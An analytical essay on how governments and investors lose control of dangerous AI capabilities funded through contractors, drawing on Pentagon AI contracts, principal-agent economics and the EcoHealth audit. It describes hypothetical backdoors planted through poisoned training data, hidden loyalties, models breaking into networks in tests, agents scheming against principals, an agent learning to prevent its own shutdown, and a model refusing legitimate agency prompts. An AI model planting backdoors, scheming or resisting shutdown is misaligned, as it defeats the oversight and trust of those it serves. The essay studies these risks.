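# Funding Dangerous AI Capabilities Through Outside Developers: How Funders Lose Control and What Can Limit the Risk

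## What it means to fund a capability and lose control of it

Governments, investors and donors fund much of the world's work on advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them pay a company, a university laboratory or a contractor to do all of the building, just as governments do for bridges and vaccines. Some AI systems have abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. A funder of such a system depends on people it does not employ to keep the system secure and to stop work at the agreed point, and it often cannot see whether they do.

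The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is an unusually well-documented example. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the department could pay under the agreement. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which the outlet sued to obtain. The Pentagon was buying prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. It was also buying briefings on how the models performed and exercises in which the companies would forecast the risks of their own coming products.

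Soldiers were also getting a model by another route. The same announcement mentions AI models inside the department's existing data platforms, including Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, choose targets and order strikes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the arrangement to November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude, Anthropic's language model, would run on classified networks through Palantir's software. That was eight months before the Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic. An officer who typed a question into Maven in early 2026 reached Claude inside another contractor's product, and *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) calls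 Palantir the main channel by which the department used the model. CSIS gives a rough estimate of 80,000 Maven users, extrapolated from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's own claim about growth.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude after a dispute over limits on military use, which has produced conflicting court rulings, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports. But it still gets AI models by the same route. According to the Palantir executive quoted in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The people who build applications on the platform choose which model to use.

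### Who pays, who builds and who uses

The *funder* is whoever pays for the development, whether a government agency, an investor or a donor. The *developer* is the laboratory, company or contractor that builds the capability. An *intermediary* is an organisation that stands between the funder and the people who do the work or use the result. In the Maven chain, the Pentagon is a funder, Anthropic was a developer and Palantir is an intermediary.

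Real organisations play more than one role. Palantir is also a developer. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that taxpayers paid for Maven Smart System, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and also ran the cloud on which Palantir offered Claude to the government, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The Pentagon only partly funds the models it uses. Investors and commercial customers almost certainly pay for most of a general-purpose model's development, while the department pays to adapt it, which gives the department less say than it would have if it had paid for everything.

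A *dangerous capability* is an AI ability that could cause mass harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. *Downstream use* is anything the developer, or anyone else who obtains the capability, does with it.

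The second of those examples is no longer hypothetical. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that language models, working with limited supervision, had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. That April, Anthropic also announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside use the model. The ability to find flaws in order to repair them can also be used to attack them. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the administration was moving to deploy Mythos across the federal government while agency heads scrambled to protect their own systems from attackers who might use it.

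### Four ways to pay, and what each lets the funder see

Money reaches developers in four main forms.

- A grant supports research that the recipient has largely designed; the funder normally receives progress reports, spending reports and publications, and may inspect records that concern the award, which seldom cover how the laboratory guards its computers.
- A purchase contract buys a specified product or service; the purchaser receives it and may test it against the specification, but sees the developer's internal workings only where the contract says so.
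- An equity investment buys part of a company; the investor receives shares and sometimes a seat on the board, and may see whatever its information rights list, which usually means accounts and budgets.
- A donation buys nothing; the donor receives whatever report the recipient has promised and may inspect only what the gift agreement or charity law opens up.

A state can use several of these at once. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor in Palantir, Mathews notes, and the Pentagon now buys Palantir's software by contract. The Pentagon has also favoured other transaction agreements, which are deals, mostly for research and prototypes, that fall outside the standard federal contracting rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms, including some with large stakes in other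 recipients.

Of the four, the purchase contract should give the clearest view, because the purchaser gets something it can test. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to vet proprietary AI systems and monitor their performance. Much of the information on risk promised in the 2025 agreements is the developers' own account. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies. Her objection seems right, though funders still have reason to ask the developer, which knows the most about what is coming. That same gap in knowledge makes the developer's answers hard for a funder to check.

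### Diversion, drift and concealment

A funder can lose control of a capability in three ways, and the protections against one may do nothing about another.

Diversion is the kind of loss of control in which the capability reaches others. For example, an energy ministry might pay a company for a model that finds flaws in power station software so that engineers can repair them. A subcontractor's employee could then copy the model and sell it to a criminal group, while the ministry still has its working model. Diversion can also happen without theft, if the developer sells the same capability to a second customer or publishes it.

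Drift occurs when the developer builds or uses more than the funder intended. Suppose a foundation pays a university laboratory to build a model that recognises worrying mutations in a virus, so that health officials get an early warning. The team finds that the model recognises these mutations better if it also learns to design them, so they train it to do both. The annual report gives the improved accuracy, which is what the foundation had asked about. The project has drifted even though nobody lied and nothing left the laboratory.

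When a funder agrees to expand a project, the expansion is not drift. The Pentagon's agreements grew through amendments, and the government redacted its descriptions of the added work in the copies it released to The Intercept. The Pentagon presumably knows what it added. But it spends public money, and a taxpayer who saw only the redacted pages could not tell whether the Pentagon had agreed to the extra work or the contractor had taken it on without approval.

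With concealment, the funder receives a system with properties it cannot see. Suppose a ministry buys a model that writes software, and someone at the developer has secretly added training examples that teach the model to leave a small flaw in any code for border control. The ministry's acceptance tests cover only payroll code, so the model passes. The most serious form of concealment is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or organisation. Concealment can also be unintentional, because training can leave a model with habits that its developer has not found.

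In a March 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon raised this fear about Claude, warning of hidden biases and backdoors (secret ways into a system). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found almost nothing in the government's record to support it. No document described how such a backdoor would work, and the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model. Both the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version before anyone used it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

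That concession removes the reason to suspect Anthropic in particular, but it should not reassure a purchaser very much, because every comparable model is still a black box. The testing provides some assurance, as does the fact that a deployed model does not change by itself, which makes it harder to corrupt remotely. Neither rules out a property that was already in the model at delivery and that no tester thought to check for.

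### How AI differs from a physical weapon

The core of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file has the whole model. An inventory would reveal a missing missile, but it won't reveal a copied model, because the original stays where it was. The new holder can also make more copies, which a missile thief can't do, or retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A large model needs expensive computers to run, which limits who could use a stolen copy but doesn't help the funder detect the theft.

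A missile also has one purpose, so officials can write rules for the missile itself, but the purpose of a general-purpose model depends on who is using it. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, while its ordinary commercial policy was stricter. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to allow the uses that the agency's mission required. Rules strict enough to stop a dangerous user had also hindered a legitimate one, and the remedy depended on knowing who the user was. A funder that wants to control what a model is used for therefore has to control who can access it for as long as the model exists.

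A purchaser can specify a missile's range before anyone builds it, but a funder cannot know in advance every ability an AI model will have. Developers train the model on an enormous body of data and then test it to learn what it can do. Some abilities turn up only months later, when somebody connects the model to better tools or finds a better way to instruct it. A list of permitted abilities, however carefully drafted, cannot cover an ability that nobody knows about at signing. The 2025 agreements justify the risk-forecasting exercises as a way for the Pentagon to avoid strategic surprise, which is a sensible precaution even with its own supplier.

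AI is easier to control than a rifle in one respect, because people can use a model without being given a copy. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests to it. The host can log every request and can cut off one user or all of them within moments, whereas nobody can recall a rifle after handing it over or monitor from a distance how its owner uses it.

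How much a funder can rely on a developer to log a model's use and shut off access depends on who runs the computers. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could do neither. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that the limits in the usage policy were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security customers included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic never received the scores and the monitor could not block anything. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

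So the Pentagon and its contractors held the means of control, which is better for a funder than nobody holding them. But Toh and Mullins doubt that the military can make full use of them, because it mostly rents its AI and has limited capacity to oversee the models and the data that feed them. Dropping Claude was also difficult, because moving the work that depends on a model takes much longer than blocking the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a deadline of late August 2026. In a report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC found people inside the department still using Claude after that date, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, attributed the delay to how deeply Claude was integrated into Maven.

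No documented catastrophe has yet followed from AI work that a funder paid for and then lost control of. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Much of the evidence about how this kind of delegation fails comes from fields with longer records, chiefly research on dangerous pathogens and the trade in cyber weapons. Neither matches AI perfectly. Working with a virus takes a laboratory and skilled people, so the biological cases probably understate how quickly a model could spread. People can copy hacking tools as easily as model weights, but a tool loses much of its value once people fix the flaw it exploits, whereas a model that can find new flaws does not lose value that way.

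## Why paying for results does not buy care

Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which the funder is the principal, who delegates a task, and the developer is the agent, who carries it out. Both want a model that works. But the developer pays for its own security, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people. If the funder could watch everything the developer did, it could write the precautions into the contract and refuse to pay when one was missing. Usually it can't, and economists call the conduct it misses *hidden action*.

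### What a result reveals about effort

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström 1979) gave the problem a mathematical form that economists still use. An agent privately chooses a level of effort, a. Effort and luck together determine a monetary result, x. The principal sees only x, so the contract sets the agent's pay by a rule, s(x), that depends only on the result. The principal looks for the rule that leaves it best off, given that the agent will refuse a contract worth less than its other options and, after signing, will choose whatever effort suits it.

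It is hard to motivate an agent who dislikes risk when its effort can't be observed. Flat pay protects the agent from bad luck but gives it no financial reason to try. Pay that depends on the result gives it a reason to try but exposes it to bad luck, so it will want more money in return. Holmström proved that under these conditions even the best contract leaves the two sides worse off than if effort were visible. His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks. With Holmström's numbers, the repairman works half as hard as he would if the owner could observe him.

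In the best contract, rewards and penalties depend on how strongly the result indicates that the developer was careless. In AI security, the result is very weak evidence either way. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year and a careful one has a 1% chance. The careless developer then has a 95% chance of a year without a leak, compared with 99% for the careful one. A funder therefore learns little about a developer's care from a year without a leak, and nothing about it from testing the model's abilities.

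Holmström also showed that any further signal, however noisy, is worth having if it carries information about effort that the result lacks. An owner who learns which part of the machine failed can stop penalising the repairman for parts outside his control. Even casual supervision can leave both sides better off, though the proof assumes the signal is free, and a real funder has to pay its inspectors.

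Harris and Raviv (1979) showed, however, that monitoring adds nothing when the agent is indifferent to risk. The principal can let such an agent keep all the gains and bear all the losses, and the agent will then take the right amount of care out of self-interest. A large company is much closer to being indifferent to risk than a repairman is. So making the developer pay for any harm it causes could solve the funder's problem, but only if the developer has enough money to cover that harm.

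### A developer that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Shavell found that under strict liability, where whoever causes harm pays for it regardless of fault, those with very few assets take no care, and that beyond a certain level, care rises with assets.

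A simplified version shows how this applies to a developer that holds the weights of a dangerous model. Proper security costs it c. The chance of a serious leak is p0 without that security and p1 with it. If there is a leak, investigators trace it to the developer with probability d, and the developer then loses L, which can't be more than everything it has. A careless developer expects to lose d × p0 × L. A careful one expects to lose d × p1 × L and has also spent c. It therefore takes care only if

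d(p0 − p1)L ≥ c.

Suppose care costs $20 million (c) and cuts the chance of a leak from 5% (p0) to 1% (p1), and the developer has a 50% chance of being penalized if a leak happens (d). Care then cuts the chance of having to pay from 2.5% to 0.5%. For that two-point reduction to be worth $20 million, the penalty has to be at least $1 billion. A developer with only $300 million to lose would save an expected $6 million by spending $20 million on care, so it doesn't. If a leak would do $10 billion of harm, care would have prevented $400 million of expected harm, 20 times its cost. Raising the fine above $300 million makes no difference, because the developer has no more to lose.

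Shavell points out that such firms also take on work they should leave alone. The careless developer in the example expects to pay $7.5 million in penalties, so any project with a larger profit looks worthwhile to it, even though the expected harm to everyone is $500 million.

This condition can fail in two ways. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call it the "disappearing defendant" problem when the injurer never comes to court, which corresponds to a low d, and the "judgment proof" problem when the injurer can't pay, which corresponds to a low L. Because d and L are multiplied, a lower d requires a higher L. If investigators could trace only one leak in ten, the penalty needed in the example would rise to $5 billion.

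These figures are illustrative, and I would not lean on any of them.

The derivation also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and cares only about average gains and losses, that care is all or nothing, that every leak does the same harm, and that spending on care leaves L unchanged. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* covers cases where relaxing such assumptions leads poor injurers to take too much care instead of too little. One reason this can happen is that a firm heading for bankruptcy would have lost the money it spends on precautions anyway, which makes them partly free. In the example, that discount is only about $100,000 because a careful developer rarely has to pay.

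A more damaging assumption is that care has no effect on d, the chance that a leak is traced to the developer. Careless developers probably keep poor logs, which makes their leaks harder to trace. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a leak and a careless one has a 5% chance, but investigators trace half of the careful developer's leaks and only a tenth of the careless one's. Each then has a 0.5% chance of having to pay, so no penalty for traced leaks, however large, gives the developer a reason to take care. A funder can avoid this problem by treating missing logs as a breach in their own right.

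In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Many startups plausibly could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money, if investors remained willing to fund them. The startups were growing so fast that such figures date quickly. For the largest developers, limited liability matters only in a very large catastrophe, but for a university laboratory or a small contractor it matters at much smaller losses. A large company can also limit its liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns little.

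### What the law can add

Courts can strengthen the incentive by applying a negligence rule, under which a developer that took proper care owes nothing even if a leak occurs. Taking care then removes the whole 2.5% chance of paying, so the penalty needed in the example falls from $1 billion to $800 million. That is still more than a developer with $300 million can pay, and the rule also requires a court to establish afterwards what precautions the developer took.

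Compulsory insurance can do more if the insurer can see the developer's precautions. With $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $25 million for a careless developer and $5 million for a careful one, and the $20 million saving is just enough to pay for the security. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium. The insurance then also protects the developer's own $300 million, so the developer has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, as Shavell warned.

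Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties, direct regulation of safety, and extending liability to parties with more money who can control the injurer, which may well include a funder. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he gives four considerations for choosing between liability after the event and rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In dangerous AI work, the second and third weigh against relying on liability. But the developer usually knows more about the risk than any regulator, which weighs against relying on rules alone. Shavell's formal treatment, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally best.

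### What inspection adds

A funder need not wait for a leak. Suppose it inspects the developer's precautions with probability m, and an inspection detects a lapse with probability q. If the developer loses L whenever the funder finds a lapse, carelessness costs it an expected m × q × L, and care is worthwhile whenever

mqL ≥ c.

With $300 million at stake and inspectors who never miss a lapse, the funder has to inspect about 7% of the time. If the inspectors find only one lapse in five, that rises to 33%. The threat of a penalty after a leak lowers the 7% to about 5%.

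Inspection works much better because it lets the funder punish carelessness, which is common, instead of a leak, which is rare. Holmström noted in a footnote that if a check reveals the agent's action perfectly and penalties can be high enough, even an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough. Limited liability rules this out by capping penalties, and the less the developer can lose, the more often the funder has to inspect.

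| Most the developer can lose | Inspection rate if inspectors find every lapse | Inspection rate if they find one in five |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 7% | 33% |
| $100 million | 20% | 100% |
| $50 million | 40% | No rate is enough |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. A funder that finds a weak password policy can often do no more than withhold the next payment, and then L is the size of that payment. The visits also have to be unannounced, or the developer can be careful only on the day of the visit. An inspector who colludes with the developer brings q close to zero.

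So the quality of inspection matters as much as its frequency. A funder that sends an accountant to check a laboratory's computers has a low q and may not know it, since a clean report looks the same whether the laboratory was careful or the accountant missed the problem.

### Milestones compete with security

So far the developer has had one decision to make, but real developers must divide limited staff among many tasks, some of which a funder can measure far more easily than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem, starting from a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the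 answers.

Their formal example is a building contractor who divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and the quality of the work, which the homeowner can't. They assume that attention given to one task comes at the expense of the other, that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects quality entirely, and that he will do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions the best contract pays a fixed fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to neglect quality entirely. This holds even if he is indifferent to risk, so it doesn't depend on the trade-off in Holmström's earlier paper.

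A funder that pays for capability milestones is in much the same position as the homeowner. It can easily verify that a model passes a benchmark, but security is mostly hard to verify. Suppose a bonus leads the developer to spend an extra week on the milestone. That week is worth $1 million to the funder but takes half a week away from security work, which is worth $3 million a week, so the funder loses $500,000 overall. It would do better without the bonus, even if it could measure the milestone perfectly.

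The result depends on the two tasks competing and on the developer doing some security work unprompted. If the tasks help each other, a milestone bonus might improve security too. For example, it might lead to more detailed logs of who changed a model, which are useful for finding both bugs and thieves. If the developer would do no security work unprompted, a fixed fee won't produce any, and the funder gives up the milestone's incentive without improving security.

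Holmström and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides flat pay. The principal can restrict the competing activity. A funder could, for instance, forbid the developer to begin a new training run until it has passed a security review. The principal can also split the work, so that one agent does the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed fee. A funder could pay a separate security team a fixed fee, but this would help only partly, since the engineers working towards the milestones also handle the model weights every day. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes his work as moving from pay for performance towards a broader view in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

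### How warnings get lost

Besides inspecting the work, a funder can learn of problems from the people doing it, who often notice them first. But their warnings may have to pass through several organisations. Suppose a subcontractor's engineer finds that someone has copied files from a server. The warning has to go through the subcontractor, then the main contractor, then a firm that manages the programme for the funder. If each of the three passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, the funder hears about only half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

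This calculation treats the three decisions as independent. If all three decision-makers tend to hold back the same warnings, perhaps because each would lose money from a delay, the funder could hear of as many as 80%. If each holds back different warnings, the figure could be as low as 40%. The 0.8 is also an assumption. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information up, even within single firms, where no contract is at risk.

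Economists have long worried about such losses. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, treated the loss of control from one level to the next as a limit on how large a firm can grow. *Hierarchical cheap talk* models a chain in which every intermediary may want to influence the final decision. If none of them randomises what it reports, adding intermediaries can't improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference. Adding one can help when some do randomise, and the order can then matter. An intermediary that can judge a technical warning may also be more useful to a funder than a direct message the funder can't understand.

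Many more warnings reach the funder if the engineer can also contact it directly. If half of all warnings arrive that way, regardless of what happens in the chain, the funder hears of about 76%. The intermediaries must not control this direct route. Government auditors who examined US grants for virus research found that one funder had relied heavily on an intermediary for its view of the work.

### When the funder would rather not know

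The analysis so far assumes that the funder wants the developer to be careful. The funder may not want this, because it too bears only part of the harm. Suppose it would bear 5% of the $10 billion. Preventing $400 million of harm through care is then worth $20 million to the funder. To get that care, it has to spend $2 million on inspection, accept a delay that costs it $8 million, and pay the developer $20 million more to cover the added security. The funder would end up $10 million worse off, so it doesn't inspect, even though inspection would leave society far better off.

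An investor is in a similar position, since a shareholder can normally lose only what it invested, while the possible gains are unlimited. A government has wider responsibilities, but it may believe that a rival state will develop the capability first, and the officials who would be blamed for a delay now are often not those who would be blamed for a leak in ten years.

Funders can also have a reason to avoid learning about a developer's lapses. An official who learns of one must either stop the project or explain later why it continued, while an official who never asked can say that the developer had promised to be careful. Liability that applies only to funders that knew of a danger strengthens this incentive. Shavell's proposal to extend liability would work better here if it applied to any funder with the power to inspect, whether or not it used that power. However, some funders would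 respond by giving up their inspection rights.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder couldn't see a problem or chose not to look. The Pentagon's limited capacity to oversee the AI it rents, for example, fits either explanation. But outsiders can check whether the funder asked for inspection rights when it had the bargaining power to get them, and how often it used any it got.

### Reputation, professional norms and repeat business

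A simple calculation of costs and penalties probably overestimates how careless companies are. Companies spend money on precautions that no court would force them to take, and the model can include several reasons for this.

Repeat business is the easiest to include. If the funder will drop a developer after a leak, the developer stands to lose its future profits from that funder as well as its assets. In the example, the developer has $300 million at stake and needs to have $1 billion, so future profits worth $700 million would close the gap. At a 10% discount rate, profits of $70 million a year forever are worth about that much. Many large contractors could meet this condition. The threat has to be credible, though, and the Pentagon's slow withdrawal from Claude is a reason to doubt that it is. Repeat business also gives the developer a strong reason to hide a leak.

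The same logic applies to a developer's reputation with other customers. Reputation encourages care only when the public learns who was responsible, so its effect is weakest for classified projects. Trout adds that a disaster at one AI company would damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Each company therefore bears only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks that distortions like this one and the race for market share matter more for the leading developers than their inability to pay.

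Ordinary market pressure gives companies some reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. This shortfall is probably larger for catastrophic risks, which the paper excludes, because customers have much less reason to pay for security that mainly protects strangers than for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them.

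Professional norms work differently because they apply before anything goes wrong and whether or not anyone could trace a leak. In the example, avoiding penalties is worth $6 million to the developer and care costs $20 million, so its managers would have to value doing the job properly at $14 million or more. A conscientious engineer can't fund that alone, but can do a lot through cheap precautions, such as locking down an account or reporting a suspicious download. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, which leaves room for such motives, but their result suggests that a large milestone bonus could crowd them out.

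### The laboratory as agent and the AI system as agent

Everything above treats the laboratory as the agent. Much recent writing applies the same economics to the AI system, with its developer or user as the principal. The two uses are easy to confuse, but evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* uses economic research on delegation to argue against the fear that capable AI systems will gradually take control from people. Hanson observed that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational and still find only modest losses from delegation. For example, a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer ministers. Delegation instead gets harder when principals can't see what agents know and do, when outcomes are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, or when agents can coordinate with each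 other.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the literature in reply and concluded that it supports neither side strongly. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models exclude an AI system doing something catastrophic that nobody had thought of, so they can't show that this is unlikely. Most models also assume that courts enforce the contracts, which may not be possible against a very powerful AI system. And a small change to the set-up can reverse the results. Hanson called objections of this kind generic excuses for ignoring a literature. Carlier and Davidson do think that new models could help estimate how much AI systems might gain at their principals' expense.

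Two of their concerns are much weaker for laboratories, because courts can enforce a contract against a laboratory and its staff are people. Brittleness is still a real concern, since a plausible change to how investigators trace leaks made every penalty in the example useless. The assumption that the principal knows all the possible actions is also a concern, because a funder of AI cannot know them all.

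Newer work looks at AI systems directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals help explain why AI agents scheme against the people they work for. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) designs experiments on language models around Holmström's 1982 result that members of a team tend to do too little when they share the proceeds and nobody can see who did what. A funder can penalise the laboratory for such problems, but the penalty affects the AI system only through how the laboratory responds.

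Repeat business makes a laboratory careful because it has something to lose, but a similar arrangement may be dangerous with an AI system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes such an arrangement for long-running AI agents, in which the prospect of continued operation sustains their effort. The paper acknowledges that this also makes shutdown a loss for the agent, and that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to prevent it. Its proposed safeguards include letting the principal reset the agent without negotiating and basing rewards on verified outcomes instead of the agent's own reports.

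## How funders lose sight of work done through grants and subawards

An organisation that wins a research grant often passes part of the work, and a share of the money, to another organisation through a *subaward*. The organisation that receives it (the subrecipient) can then make subawards of its own. US rules make each recipient responsible for monitoring the organisations it pays. The funding agency has no direct relationship with subrecipients, so it mostly learns what the recipient knows and reports.

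The best-documented failure of this arrangement involves research on bat viruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese government laboratory, which carried out experiments. The institute's role was like that of the developer in an AI project.

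### The EcoHealth audit

The fullest account is HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. It covers three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million between 2014 and 2021, of which EcoHealth passed $1.8 million to eight subrecipients. The auditors interviewed officials on both sides, read their emails and reports, and reviewed 12 subrecipient agreements and 150 payments worth $2.6 million. The payments were not a statistical sample, so the errors found in them cannot be projected onto the rest. The auditors assessed whether NIH and EcoHealth had followed the rules, not whether the science was dangerous.

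In May 2016, NIH staff read a progress report and told EcoHealth that the work might be gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. The government had paused new funding for some research of this kind in 2014. EcoHealth replied that its viruses, which combined parts of different coronaviruses, were highly unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to stop the experiments and tell NIH if any of the viruses grew much better than expected. NIH accepted the argument and made the offer a condition of the award. By 2018, the terms required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain.

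This was a reasonable way to handle an experiment whose result nobody could know in advance. But the warning would reach NIH only if the Wuhan institute measured the growth, EcoHealth recognised what the measurement meant and reported it, and NIH read the report.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of work was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. HHS policy required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, and the auditors found no evidence that it did so until July 2021. After reading the report, NIH staff concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold threshold and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

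EcoHealth denies that it was late. It told the auditors that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, that NIH then renewed the grant for five years, and that the renewal locked them out of the online system. It said that NIH did not answer their questions or return their calls, and that they assumed everything was in order because work continued. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had started the report in July 2019, but found no evidence that it had finished uploading it or told NIH of a technical problem. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) later listed a forensic report on the system's logs among its evidence. On either account, NIH committed to five more years without having read the results of the year that had just ended.

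### What counts as telling the funder

The two sides also disagree about whether EcoHealth broke its duty to notify. EcoHealth said it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018 and had then discussed that report with NIH by phone. It also argued that the award did not use the phrase "immediately notify" and gave no deadline. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed to the June 2018 award notice, which did require immediate notification, and agreed with NIH that an annual progress report doesn't meet that requirement. But the auditors also found that NIH had never explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it.

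EcoHealth's scientific objection is harder to dismiss. The experiment counted copies of viral genetic material in mice, which includes material from dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth argued that virologists normally use "growth" to mean the number of infectious viruses, which nobody had measured. The difference between the strains had also disappeared by the end of the experiment, and the number of mice was small. The auditors took no position on these points. The condition may have flagged a harmless result, but even if EcoHealth is wrong, the loose wording gave it a respectable defence. A funder that relies on a threshold needs to specify the measurement as well as the number.

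NIH could not tell whether the two annual reports described one experiment or two. In November 2021 it asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, which might have answered the question. EcoHealth's agreement with the Wuhan institute gave EcoHealth the right to examine such records. It forwarded NIH's request, but the institute never supplied the records.

By then the institute had little reason to cooperate. In April 2020, about 18 months earlier, NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying it, so it had no further payments to lose by refusing. The pandemic had also made the research a matter of dispute between the Chinese and US governments. EcoHealth cited both the order and the dispute in its defence. The auditors accepted that the circumstances were difficult but held that EcoHealth still had a duty to secure access.

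EcoHealth's staff met people from its partner institute in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and in the later years EcoHealth also completed risk assessments and monitoring checklists. This gave EcoHealth a working relationship with the institute, but the original records stayed in Wuhan. A funder can avoid that problem by requiring copies of raw records before each payment, while the laboratory still wants the money. This should be easier in AI than in biology, because the records of a training run are already digital.

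The auditors had much more success checking the accounts. They identified $89,171 in improper charges, including a $5 alcoholic drink and a $19 overpayment to a consultant. EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some of the items. It pointed out that the sum was roughly 1% of its grants and said this meant it had complied with the rules 99% of the time. That figure measures spending and doesn't cover the experiments, so a funder that relied on financial audits alone would have seen a grant in fairly good order.

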